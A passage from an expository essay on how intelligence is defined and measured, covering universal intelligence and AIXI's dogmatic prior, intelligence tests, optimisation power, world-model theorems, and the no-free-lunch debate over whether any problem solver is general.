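Hibbard therefore proposed measures with a limited set of environments. One version uses finite-state machines and sets a minimum and maximum number of states. The minimum stops a few tiny environments from dominating the average, and the maximum allows complex environments to count as much as simple ones or more. But if all machines of the same size count equally and no state ever repeats, every agent gets the same score, a result closely related to the no-free-lunch theorem. Hibbard finally suggested writing environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations,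 because people describe the physical world largely with numbers. That would give environments like ours more weight in the average, but the measure would then depend on facts about our world.

### When the ideal agent starts with bad beliefs

The choice of language determines both the scoring and AIXI's initial beliefs. Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that a bad choice can make AIXI behave in almost any way. Their theorem is about universal mixtures, which are combinations that give some weight to every environment in a class slightly larger than Legg and Hutter's. A choice of language determines such a mixture.

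The theorem applies to any computable policy π (a rule for acting that a computer could follow), any universal mixture ξ and any number ε above 0. For each choice of these three, there is a universal mixture ξ′ under which π's next action is the only optimal one whenever the agent has so far acted as π would and π's expected future value under ξ is more than ε.

To prove it, Leike and Hutter add an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, it gets no reward from then on, a condition they call hell. The agent starts out believing strongly that it is in this environment, and nothing it sees while following π can weaken that belief, because its observations would be the same either way.

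If ε is 0.01, the agent gives the threat a probability of about 0.99 for as long as it obeys. Disobeying brings reward only if the threat is empty, so it is worth at most 0.0099. Obeying is worth more than 0.01, so the agent obeys. Leike and Hutter call these initial beliefs the dogmatic prior because the threat of hell keeps AIXI following an arbitrary doctrine.

Universal intelligence scores depend on the choice of language. If AIXI is built with one language and scored with another, its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. Even if AIXI is left unchanged, the scoring language can put nearly all the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to maximum reward forever. AIXI then scores close to 0, while other agents can score close to 1. Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily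 close to the maximum if the language is chosen to suit it. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

The problem affects ordinary tasks too. If the doctrine is a policy that predicts only every third digit of a binary sequence correctly, a dogmatic AIXI will be right a third of the time, while random guessing is right half the time. With a row of slot machines, it can keep playing a poor one forever as long as that machine pays something. Legg and Hutter had listed such problems among those where AIXI is certain to perform optimally eventually. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) accepts the correction and notes that AIXI with a bad prior may never come to act optimally.

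The underlying fault is too little exploration. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy, but it may never find out what other actions would have led to. Another theoretical agent, BayesExp, explores more and approaches the best possible average performance whatever the language. However, it has to try actions even when it calculates that they are likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

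Leike and Hutter agree that the languages in their proofs are unnatural, but it is hard to say which languages are natural and admit only those. The physicist Markus Müller tried to derive a stable set of weights over all languages from how easily each can simulate the others, but proved that none exists. Requiring short translations doesn't help much either. For ε = 0.01, an old program needs only seven extra bits to run in the dogmatic language. Translations in the other direction are longer, but limiting their length requires already having a standard language to translate into.

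Averaging over languages still requires an arbitrary choice. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies a predictor that puts weights on languages as well as on programs. If it includes all universal languages, the possible starting beliefs are the same as those from choosing a single language, so the arbitrary choice is now how to weight the languages.

These results show that mathematics alone doesn't determine a single ranking of agents. They don't show that the languages people would actually choose lead to different conclusions about which agents are intelligent. Researchers can test whether they do, at least roughly.

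### Turning the definition into a test

Because Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable, nobody can calculate an agent's exact universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter don't regard this as a fault in the definition. They compare it to the definition of randomness as the absence of any pattern, which mathematicians use even though no one can check a sequence for every possible pattern. If randomness were instead defined as passing a fixed list of tests, someone could design a sequence that passed them all despite having an obvious pattern. In their view, researchers should keep the definition and improve the tests.

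Legg and Joel Veness tested an approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They chose a simple programming language, generated environments from random programs in it, and scored learning agents on those environments. In all their tests, the agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher. Because this was the first language they tried, they took its success as a sign that the language wasn't special, but they admitted that they had tried only one.

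José Hernández-Orallo's C-test, from the late 1990s, avoids some of these problems by asking only for predictions. It uses letter sequences of known complexity. The sequence a, d, g, j continues with m and has a complexity of 9, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x continues with g and has a complexity of 12. Each question has one explanation that is much simpler than any other, which makes the answer less dependent on the language. People's C-test scores correlated strongly with their scores on a conventional IQ test. But other researchers then wrote a specialised program that did reasonably well on typical IQ questions, which suggested that tests of this sort measure only part of intelligence in machines. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) presents a version of the C-test that uses large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, as its reference.

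Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, set out to build a test in which the agent must act as well as predict. They found that sampling environments with Legg and Hutter's weights works badly. An environment with a complexity of one bit would be drawn half the time, and the 16 or so environments of at most four bits would carry about 95% of the weight. A genius who was clumsy at very simple things would therefore score poorly. Many simple environments are also useless for testing an agent, because they give the same reward whatever it does.

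Adding complex environments doesn't guarantee harder problems. Suppose an environment requires 20 choices between left and right, and only one sequence of choices leads to a rich and difficult world. The program for this environment is long, but an agent that chooses at random has about one chance in a million of seeing the difficult part.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe made four main changes:

- They admit only environments in which, at every point, the agent's next few actions can still affect its total reward. An agent can make irreversible mistakes, but it can't end up in Leike and Hutter's hell. This doesn't block Hibbard's construction, which works with any environment.
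- They limit the number of actions in each environment.
- They replace Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure that adds the logarithm of the program's slowest response time to its length. With logarithms to base 2, a program that needs 1,024 steps for its slowest response counts as 10 bits more complex than its length alone.
- They adapt the difficulty to the agent. The tester can stop at any time, and a longer test gives a more accurate score.

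In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave a prototype test to people and to Q-learning, a basic program that learns from rewards. The program's scores were competitive with the people's. This fits Legg and Hutter's suspicion that people may not rank far above simple learning programs on such a measure. It could equally mean that the test missed most of what makes people intelligent, and one trial isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

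These tests have time limits, but Legg and Hutter deliberately left the amount of computing an agent needs out of their definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They accept that efficiency matters to people who build agents. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), which studies energy use, starts from their formula but calls it practically uncomputable and replaces it with a finite list of tasks. As with the repairers, someone then has to choose the tasks and their weights.

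### Money and bodies

The formula makes the reply to the billion-dollar objection from *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources* more exact. If two environments differ only in the agent's bank balance, an agent might have a value of 0.3 in the poor one and 0.8 in the rich one. Giving it the money moves it from the first to the second, but its universal intelligence already includes both values, each with its own weight. The money changes the environment μ but not the agent π, so the score stays the same.

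The person who gave this reply said that Legg and Hutter's measure evaluates learning algorithms, and that reasoning ability is the only thing an agent brings to every environment. One algorithm could be more charismatic than another, because it could have social skills or learn them quickly, but it couldn't be physically stronger, since strength is part of the environment.

The post's author answered that a billion dollars would have helped people in any job and any country from 1900 to 2020, which is surely a wide range. Knowing when American presidents were born and died helps much less often, yet people usually count factual knowledge as part of intelligence. So the informal sentence about a wide range of environments doesn't exclude money by itself. The formula excludes money by separating the agent from its environment, and the author accepted that the definition works once that assumption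 is explicit.

The division is hardest to maintain for the hardware that runs an agent. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* treats a system as an algorithm together with its hardware, so the system's measured intelligence depends on both. Having a billion dollars wouldn't raise an AI system's score, but spending it on faster processors might, if they let the system work out better actions in the time available. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines how the theory behind AIXI breaks down when the agent is part of its environment.

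Rewards raise a similar problem. Legg and Hutter admit that the universe doesn't hand out rewards. In people, the pain of touching something hot arises inside the body, so one might count rewards as part of the agent. But an agent with full control of its own rewards could give itself the maximum, and the measure would become meaningless. Legg and Hutter say a separate goal system would be more accurate, but they keep rewards in the environment for simplicity.

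The post instead proposes defining intelligence as the abilities that help an agent both choose plans that serve its values and carry them out. Money, strength and charisma mainly help with carrying plans out. A well-meaning person with a harmful plan might notice the mistake if they became more intelligent, but would only do more harm if they became richer. Under this definition, greater intelligence no longer guarantees higher average success, because a good plan can still fail for lack of money, strength or other people's help.

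## Intelligence as an ability that causes success in many domains

If intelligence is defined as an ability instead of a score, whether it brings success is a question of fact. Yudkowsky and others argue that it does in almost every domain, because much the same ability lets people design bridges, plan harvests and win elections. To compare people with animals and machines, they need a measure that works regardless of what each agent wants.

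### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures how small a target an agent manages to hit. The calculation requires a ranking of the possible outcomes by the agent's own preferences, and a way to count them:

optimisation power = log₂(all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

An outcome in the best 1/1,024 of possible outcomes counts as 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Each additional bit halves that fraction. Suppose Beth has ten errands, which she can do in 3,628,800 different orders, and wants to drive as little as possible. If she picks one of the best 3,500 orders, she achieves about 10 bits. If only one order is the shortest and she finds it, she achieves almost 22 bits.

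An average of rewards wouldn't work as well here. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* points out that multiplying all of an agent's payoffs by five doesn't change what it wants, so the payoffs of agents with different goals aren't comparable. The share of outcomes doesn't change either, so it can be used to compare Beth with a driver who wants the most scenic route.

The result still depends on what counts as a possible outcome. If Beth's outcomes include every way of spending the afternoon, the same trip counts as many more bits. One also has to know what the agent wants. If 30 coin flips produce a jumbled sequence, one could suppose that somebody wanted exactly that sequence and achieved 30 bits. Yudkowsky would accept such a goal only if assuming it allowed a shorter description of the events than listing them.

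A commenter raised a harder problem by comparing the task of outputting 10 million identical binary digits with that of outputting 10 million that play as a pleasant song. Only two sequences, all ones and all zeros, meet the first goal, so that task scores 9,999,999 bits. Far more sequences make a pleasant song, so the song scores fewer bits, even though composing is difficult and a few lines of code can solve the first task. Yudkowsky replied that the first task is easy only for someone who sees the rule, and would be the harder one for an agent trying sequences blindly. His reply is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but it means that bits measure how rare a result is, not how much thought it took.

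### Efficiency and breadth

Yudkowsky therefore defines intelligence more narrowly, as "efficient cross-domain optimization". He includes "efficient" so that a measure of intelligence would rank human engineers above natural selection. Natural selection produced eyes, wings and brains without foresight, but it had 3.85 billion years and, by Yudkowsky's reckoning, the chance to run about 10⁴⁴ experiments. Human engineers with the same time and number of trials would produce far better designs. To account for this difference, Yudkowsky proposed dividing optimisation power by the resources used.

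Dividing bits by resources is a crude measure, as Yudkowsky admits. Suppose one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing steps and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both have the same ratio, but random guessing would take about a trillion guesses to hit a 40-bit target and about a trillion times as many to hit an 80-bit one. If each guess takes one step, the first mind could be guessing at random, while the second must have a much better method. Yudkowsky accepts that it may only be possible to rank agents that have the same resources.

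"Cross-domain" excludes agents such as AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. *General intelligence*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, observes that many things besides the moves affect who wins a real game of Go, including how well the human player slept. An AI system that understood telephones and people could work out that a prank call at night would help it win. AlphaGo couldn't, because it could plan only in terms of legal moves. An agent that understands more of the causes of an outcome has more ways to bring it about.

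### Two rival definitions

The economist Robin Hanson thought that dividing by resources made little sense. He suggested a production function, which gives a system's output on a task as a function of its inputs and features. For example, the number of lifts that Erin repairs in a week depends on her hours, her tools, her supply of spare parts and her intelligence. An economist would hold everything else fixed and ask how many more lifts she would repair if her intelligence rose slightly. She might repair several more in a well-stocked workshop, but no more in one that has run out of parts.

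Yudkowsky's main objection was that a measure of intelligence should allow comparisons between agents with different goals, and should work by observation, without assuming what an agent wants. He doubted that a production function could do this. Production functions also suit goods that one can add up and price, but two copies of a file are worth little more than one, and each new drug design or scientific hypothesis is different from the last. Market prices don't solve this, because somebody has to work out what things are worth before there is a price. They also reflect only what differences among humans are worth, which Yudkowsky illustrated by asking how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund.

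These are serious practical problems, and Hanson agreed that it is hard to say which of a system's features count as its intelligence. But a production function is better suited to testing whether intelligence brings success, because the measured effect could turn out to be zero. Yudkowsky's definition, like Legg and Hutter's, already counts success as part of intelligence.

Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence also compares what an agent achieves with what it had to work with, but the achievement is learning. Intelligence in this sense is how efficiently a system acquires skills over a chosen set of tasks, called the scope, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Priors are what the system knows or can do before it starts learning, and experience is the practice or data it then receives. Generalising is difficult when tasks differ greatly from anything the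 system's priors and experience have prepared it for. Carla, who needs ten practice jobs to learn a new machine, is more intelligent by this definition than Erin, who needs a thousand, if they started with the same knowledge. A chess program with enough built-in knowledge can be highly skilled while hardly learning at all. Chollet designed a set of visual puzzles called ARC to test this kind of efficiency.

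### The argument from human beings

None of these definitions shows that a single ability leads to success in many domains. The main evidence for that is the human species. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but people learned to build both, and also skyscrapers and space probes, although their ancestors never did any of these things. *General intelligence* infers that human brains have something chimpanzee brains lack, which lets people learn a huge variety of domains. A separate talent for each domain would be a poor explanation, because evolution could not have selected for a talent at building space probes. The argument compares people with chimpanzees, so it doesn't rest on *g*, which concerns differences among people.

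The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their dominance mainly to culture, the tools and know-how that groups accumulate over many generations, and much less to the brainpower of individuals. He gives the example of the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who starved in 1861 in a part of the Australian interior where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The Yandruwandha knew how to prepare nardoo, a local plant that the explorers ate without the proper treatment. Henrich also cites an experiment in which two-and-a-half-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on tests of space, quantity and cause, but were much better at learning from others.

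The usual reply is that culture itself needs explaining. Chimpanzees live in groups and learn some habits from each other, such as cracking nuts with stones, but they have never built up anything like human technology. So some difference between human and chimpanzee minds must let people accumulate culture. That is right, but the difference might be a talent for copying and teaching rather than for solving unfamiliar problems. The experiment with children fits that possibility but isn't decisive, because the children's brains were far from mature, and adults who do better have also had years of teaching.

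In both explanations, people have an ability that helps them in many domains, but the explanations differ on how much it helps a person who is alone. In Legg and Hutter's terms, teachers and inherited tools are part of the environment, as money is. If Henrich is right, the human advantage over other apes is largest in environments that contain other knowledgeable people, and could be small in many others.

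Even if people have a general ability, other minds might combine breadth and skill differently. Humans also inherited special abilities for running, throwing stones and outwitting each other. *General intelligence* warns that a mind without these might learn a wider range of domains than a chimpanzee and still be weaker than a person overall, so it advises against using "artificial general intelligence" to mean human-level AI. A general mind also can't necessarily solve every problem. For example, someone could scramble a long random string with a secure code and build a simple program that stores the original. That program could recover the string, but no general agent could without inspecting the program or tricking it.

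### What different tasks might share

If one ability helps with many tasks, those tasks must have something in common. *General intelligence* gives the example of an ancient Greek comparing a ship's captain, a smith and a spearman. Their work looks completely different, but someone who knew about the brain might notice that all three make fine movements and correct their errors as they go, which is one of the things the cerebellum is thought to do. An improvement to the cerebellum would therefore help all three. The entry calls this example hugely oversimplified.

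Tasks vary greatly in how much they have in common. A program that can drive blue cars can almost certainly drive red ones, but a program that plays noughts and crosses is no help in recognising cats. The entry argues that people underestimate the overlap because they see the surface differences between tasks but not the mental work behind them, though it acknowledges that an argument about people's biases can't establish facts about tasks. People can also overestimate the overlap, as when some wrongly expected that only a general AI could play Go better than humans.

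Knowledge of how the world works is a more precise candidate for the common core. Beth's map helps with every errand because it shows her where each turn leads. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that an agent competent at a rich enough set of goals must have learned a similar model of where its actions lead. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no such model, because an agent can keep sensing the world directly.

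*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term "world model" for everything from video generators to learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it to mean a set of estimates, accurate to within a stated error, of the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state.

### How the proof works

The theorem makes these assumptions about the environment:

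- It has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent always sees which state it is in.
- The probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, and never change.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent.

A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the office eventually, then park at the next step", or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is its number of subgoals. The agent doesn't act at random, and on every goal up to depth *n*, it must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, where δ is its failure rate.

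The proof recovers the agent's knowledge from its choices between bets. Suppose Beth will drive into a lane ten times, and each time it is clear with probability 0.7. Before she sets off, she must bet that it will be clear either "at most *r* times" or "more than *r* times". "More than 6" wins with probability 0.65 and "at most 7" wins with probability 0.62, so a perfect agent switches from "more than" to "at most" when *r* goes from 6 to 7. Someone who saw only the bets could work out that the lane is clear with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 trips, the range would narrow to between about 0.694 and 0.704. Repeating this for every state, action and next state yields a model of the whole environment.

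Imperfect agents blur the switching point. With a failure rate of 0.5, Beth could bet either way when *r* is 6 or 7, but at 5 or 8 the wrong bet would cost her too much. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in estimating a probability *P* is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

If *P* is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and *n* is 101, the error is at most about 0.075. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 10,001 must know the same probability to within about 0.022. Long plans therefore require accurate knowledge even from an agent that usually fails. The bound is weak for rare events. If the true probability is 0.001, the same agent's error can be as large as about 0.0014, more than the probability itself.

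Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered deeper goals.

### Why breadth matters

Success at a single goal requires much less knowledge. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) studied agents that act perfectly for one reward function. If all environments are equally likely beforehand, learning such an agent's policy gives exactly *s* × log₂(*a*) bits of information about its environment, where *s* is the number of states and *a* the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, whereas a full model consists of 1,900 independent probabilities. An agent that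 cares only about the next step needs no model. Richens and colleagues prove that its choices need not reveal anything definite about the probabilities, since it can succeed by knowing which action is best without knowing how good that action is.

This contrast supports the idea of a common core, because an agent that can pursue many long goals needs knowledge that a specialist can do without. But Harwood and colleagues call the goals in the proof unnatural and note that succeeding at them is equivalent to modelling the environment's probabilities. For example, an agent that bets well on how often a lane will be clear almost has to know that frequency, while everyday errands may require less knowledge of the environment.

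Several papers from 2026 test how far the result extends. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes that an agent is competent on average rather than at every goal, and allows it to randomise. Nayebi argues that such an agent can't make serious mistakes often. In the bet with *r* at 6, an agent that loses no more than 5% of the attainable success can choose the wrong side at most about 11% of the time, so its choices still show which side is likelier. Nayebi also stresses that tasks force an agent to learn only the distinctions they test.

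*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the original assumption is too demanding for goals of unlimited depth. For any failure rate below 1, every imperfect agent in the class studied will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. Small shortfalls compound, so an agent that does 99% as well as possible on each step does less than 1% as well as possible over 500 steps in a row. Lu and colleagues conclude that real agents have reliable models only of parts of their world. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for agents that carry out tasks described in ordinary language. In its tests with tabletop robots, partial models led to higher rewards than full ones.

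*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything. Even an agent to which all states look identical must know the environment's probabilities. This is because the goals refer to the hidden states and have no deadline, so the agent can place its bet, wander at random and win without ever finding out that it has won. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it might not need to know the hidden world.

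The original theorem is also about many goals in one environment, but the claim that intelligence brings success is about many environments. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) takes a step towards that wider claim. If two towns have an identical-looking junction, but the office is to the left in one and to the right in the other, a driver who does well in both must remember something that tells the towns apart. This assumes the driver already does well in both towns, and leaves open how a driver learns a new one.

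These theorems also don't prove that knowledge causes success, since they assume that an agent is successful and derive what it knows. Richens and colleagues say they can't tell whether an agent uses its model to plan. An accurate model of an environment is in principle enough to find a good course of action for any goal there, but the calculation may take too long in practice, as it would for AIXI.

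## The argument that no problem solver is general

The case for a general ability rests mainly on human beings, but Goldfeder and colleagues deny that humans are general. In their view, evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and people overlook everything outside that range. One member of the group, the computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, had earlier said on a podcast that human generality is "simply an illusion", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

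### The case for specialists

People usually call humans general because an educated adult can do many different things, or because humanity as a whole can train somebody for almost any job. Goldfeder and colleagues consider both reasons circular, because the list of tasks comes from what humans already do. They give the example of Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. The best programs are far stronger than Carlsen, and writing one that beats him is no longer particularly difficult, so he is good at chess only by human standards. LeCun's explanation is that people don't have enough memory to search through the possible moves.

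The example shows that the best human is weak at chess compared with what is possible. But generality depends on how evenly success is spread across problems, and a chess program that beats Carlsen may be unable to do anything else. Moravec's paradox is better evidence that no problem solver is general. Chess is harder than walking for people but turned out to be much easier for computers. Human success therefore depends heavily on what evolution prepared people for, as well as on how difficult a task is.

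Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if an agent divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none, and a rival that concentrates on a few will do better at those. Neural networks can suffer from a similar problem called negative transfer, in which tasks compete for a network's capacity and training on one harms performance on another. The group concludes that different AI systems should handle tasks as different as predicting how proteins fold and folding laundry.

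This argument depends on the assumption that work on one task helps little with the others. Suppose Alice and Beth each have 100 hours to prepare for 10,000 possible trips. If Alice studies every route separately, she has 36 seconds for each. Beth can spend all 100 hours studying the map, which helps with every trip. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure, so the question is how much structure real tasks share.

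*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 forum post, illustrates how whether a generalist is more powerful than a specialist depends on the effort needed to build each. It scores social, spatial and scientific intelligence from 0 to 100 and multiplies the three scores to get an agent's power. Suppose that designs with scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) take equal effort to build. Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most specialised design is the most powerful, even though multiplication penalises weak areas. But if the same effort could produce a generalist with scores of (15, 15, 15), its power of 3,375 would be the highest.

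A commenter asked why, if specialists are the better design, evolution hadn't produced species that specialise in chemical engineering or programming before people learned to do both. The post's author doubted that evolution was a good guide, and suggested that a little understanding and planning achieves a lot when each generation builds on the last.

Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead of generality. Such a system could learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure this intelligence by how fast the system acquires new skills, since a list of skills to test would never end. However, they don't specify what makes a task useful, so somebody still has to decide how much each kind of task matters.

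### General or universal

In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Universal intelligence, as Legg and Hutter define it, concerns success across all computable environments. Hassabis calls a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and large AI models as approximations of a Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program.

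Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it is learning. Carlsen has limited memory and limited time at the chessboard, but Hassabis found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people are neither general nor universal in these senses. They doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine. If it is, they argue, people still have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

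Neither standard is much use for comparing agents. With unlimited time and paper, a clerk following written instructions could run any program, so Hassabis's standard would make Alice as general as Beth. Goldfeder and colleagues' standard is too strict, because every finite agent fails it. There are 2^1,000,000 possible lists of yes-or-no answers to a million questions, and almost all of them have so little pattern that describing one takes about a million bits. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* makes a similar point, that people would be very bad at predicting what a random complicated program does, to which a commenter replied that nothing with limited computing power could do it.

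### A theorem about unseen cases

Goldfeder and colleagues support their position with a no-free-lunch theorem, which they summarise as the result that no single method works best for every problem. The theorems prove the stronger result that all methods do equally well on average when every possible problem counts the same. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version that can be proved by counting.

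Suppose a machine has *n* buttons, and each button always displays the same one of *k* numbers. A learner has tried *m* of the buttons and has to predict what another will display. The proof has three steps:

- The machines that fit the observations can differ only on the *n* − *m* untried buttons. Each of those has *k* possibilities, so there are *k*^(*n*−*m*) such machines.
- Now choose any untried button and any number it might display. That settles one more button, which leaves *k*^(*n*−*m*−1) machines.
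- This count is the same for every number, so each number appears on that button in exactly 1/*k* of the machines that fit. Whatever the learner predicts, it will be right for 1/*k* of them.

In Ebtekar and colleagues' example, *n* and *k* are both 19. The buttons are labeled 0 to 18, and each displays a number from 0 to 18. Buttons 4, 8 and 11 display their own labels. These observations fit 19¹⁶ machines, about 288 quintillion. Button 0 displays 0 on 19¹⁵ of them, about 15 quintillion, and displays each of the other 18 numbers on just as many. Most people would still guess that it displays 0.

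One rival rule is to calculate *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11) for button *x* and display the remainder after dividing by 19. The product is zero for buttons 4, 8 and 11, so this rule fits all three observations. For button 0 the product is −352, which leaves a remainder of 9.

This rule belongs to a family no larger than the one containing "each button displays its own number". There are 19², or 361, straight-line rules, and there are also 361 rules of the form *x*³ − 4*x*² + *ax* + *b*. Family size is therefore no reason to reject this rule, even if it seems designed to fit the data. Choosing from a small family makes a rule less likely to fit by accident, but doesn't show which small family contains the true rule. A preference for straight lines is an inductive bias, an assumption the learner makes about unseen cases before it has any data on them.

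Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, describe a simple case in which all methods of prediction have the same spread of results as well as the same average, so none is more reliable or more erratic than another. Someone predicts on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Every method gets all three mornings right in one history, two right in three histories, one right in another three, and none right in the last. This is true both of a method that expects the same as yesterday and of one that expects the opposite.

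### Why experience cannot supply the bias

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a learner can't discover from experience which kinds of rule are common if every series of problems counts equally. They give each possible machine its own number, so that a series of machines becomes one larger machine. Its first button displays the first machine's number, its second button displays the second machine's number, and so on. The counting theorem applies to this larger machine too. Among all the series that match the machines seen so far, each possible machine comes next equally often. Someone who has met a thousand machines whose buttons all displayed their own numbers therefore can't infer that the next one will be similar.

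The theorem also applies to evolution. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed response to each of 19 numbered inputs. Each day the creatures receive one input, and only those that respond with the same number survive. After days with inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors respond correctly to those three. But if every possible set of responses was equally common at the start, only one survivor in 19 will respond correctly to a new input on the fourth day.

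Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that real evolution avoided this problem because simple responses were more common in its starting population. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, so this bias was present from the start and evolution could build on it.

### The same result for search

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar theorem for search. A searcher looks for the best value among a finite number of places and can use what it has found to decide where to look next. The length of a search is the number of different places examined, ignoring thinking time and repeat visits. Over all possible arrangements of values, every method is equally likely to produce any given series of values. On average, a method that always moves towards higher values therefore finds the highest value no sooner than one that always moves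 towards lower values.

For example, suppose a prospector can drill at three sites, each of which may contain gold. There are eight possible arrangements. Whatever order the prospector chooses, he finds gold in the first hole in four arrangements, not until the second in two, and not until the third in one. The remaining arrangement has no gold. Letting the first result decide where to drill second makes no difference, because gold is equally likely at either remaining site.

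Methods with equal averages don't always tie when compared problem by problem. In the earlier cycle of three agents, A and B had the same three scores in a different order, yet A beat B in two of the three environments. Wolpert and Macready note that such head-to-head comparisons can also distinguish search methods.

### What the theorems rule out

The theorems rule out an average advantage when all possible problems count equally. For search, the exact condition is slightly broader. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) cites a proof that all methods do equally well on average if and only if any two problems that differ only in where their values are located have equal weight. For example, knowing that exactly one of the three sites contains gold doesn't help the prospector choose where to drill unless some sites are more likely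 than others to have it.

This gives Goldfeder and colleagues less support than they suggest. When all problems are weighted equally, a specialist's average is no higher than a generalist's. The theorems apply even to agents with unlimited energy, so they don't depend on finite resources. They also don't apply to universal intelligence, which gives simpler environments more weight, although what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe them. Adaptability doesn't avoid the theorems' limits, because the theorem about a series of problems applies to learning new skills as well as to having them.

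Equal weights are also a peculiar assumption because they make each unseen answer as unpredictable as a fair coin toss, whatever the learner has already seen. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, which explains why no method learns well.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that the theorems are no reason to believe that real problems have equal weights. He uses equal weights as a mathematical tool. But he warns that showing that the weights are unequal isn't enough to determine which method to use. If one method does better than another under some distributions over problems, it does correspondingly worse under the rest. A method's performance depends on how well it matches the actual distribution.

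Wolpert illustrates this with two scientists who choose from the same set of learning methods after testing each one on data they held back during training. The first scientist uses the method that did best on the test, a standard procedure called cross-validation, and the second uses the method that did worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the second scientist does as well as the first. Hardly anyone would copy the second scientist, but Wolpert says nobody has yet formally stated the assumption about the world that makes the first one's choice better.

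### Evidence that real problems share structure

The usual reply to the theorems is that the real world has structure. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption that any observation is equally possible "absurd when applied to any real world situations". The website AISafety.info says that a general AI has to do well only in our universe, not in universes without structure. But one learner can succeed widely only if many different real problems share the kind of structure it is good at finding.

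Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024, first released in 2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested whether the correct answers in real datasets are random. If all possible data were equally likely, there would be less than a one-in-a-million chance that any program could shorten a string of data by 21 bits or more. They used trained neural networks to compress the correct answers for several collections of images and tables. The answers for the image collections shrank enough to reject, with extremely high confidence, the idea that they were random.

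They also gave a network designed for images data unrelated to images, such as records of airline delays and clicks on web pages. They turned each record into a picture in which each pixel stood for one item in the record. Neighbouring pixels had no special relationship, so the network's built-in assumptions about images were of no use. The network still performed well, and a preference for simple rules accounted for nearly all of its success.

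Other experiments measured that preference directly. The language model GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed longer formulas, and the preference for simple sequences was stronger in its larger versions. Even untrained copies of GPT-2 with randomly set parameters tended to produce repetitive strings such as 0000000000 and 0101010101.

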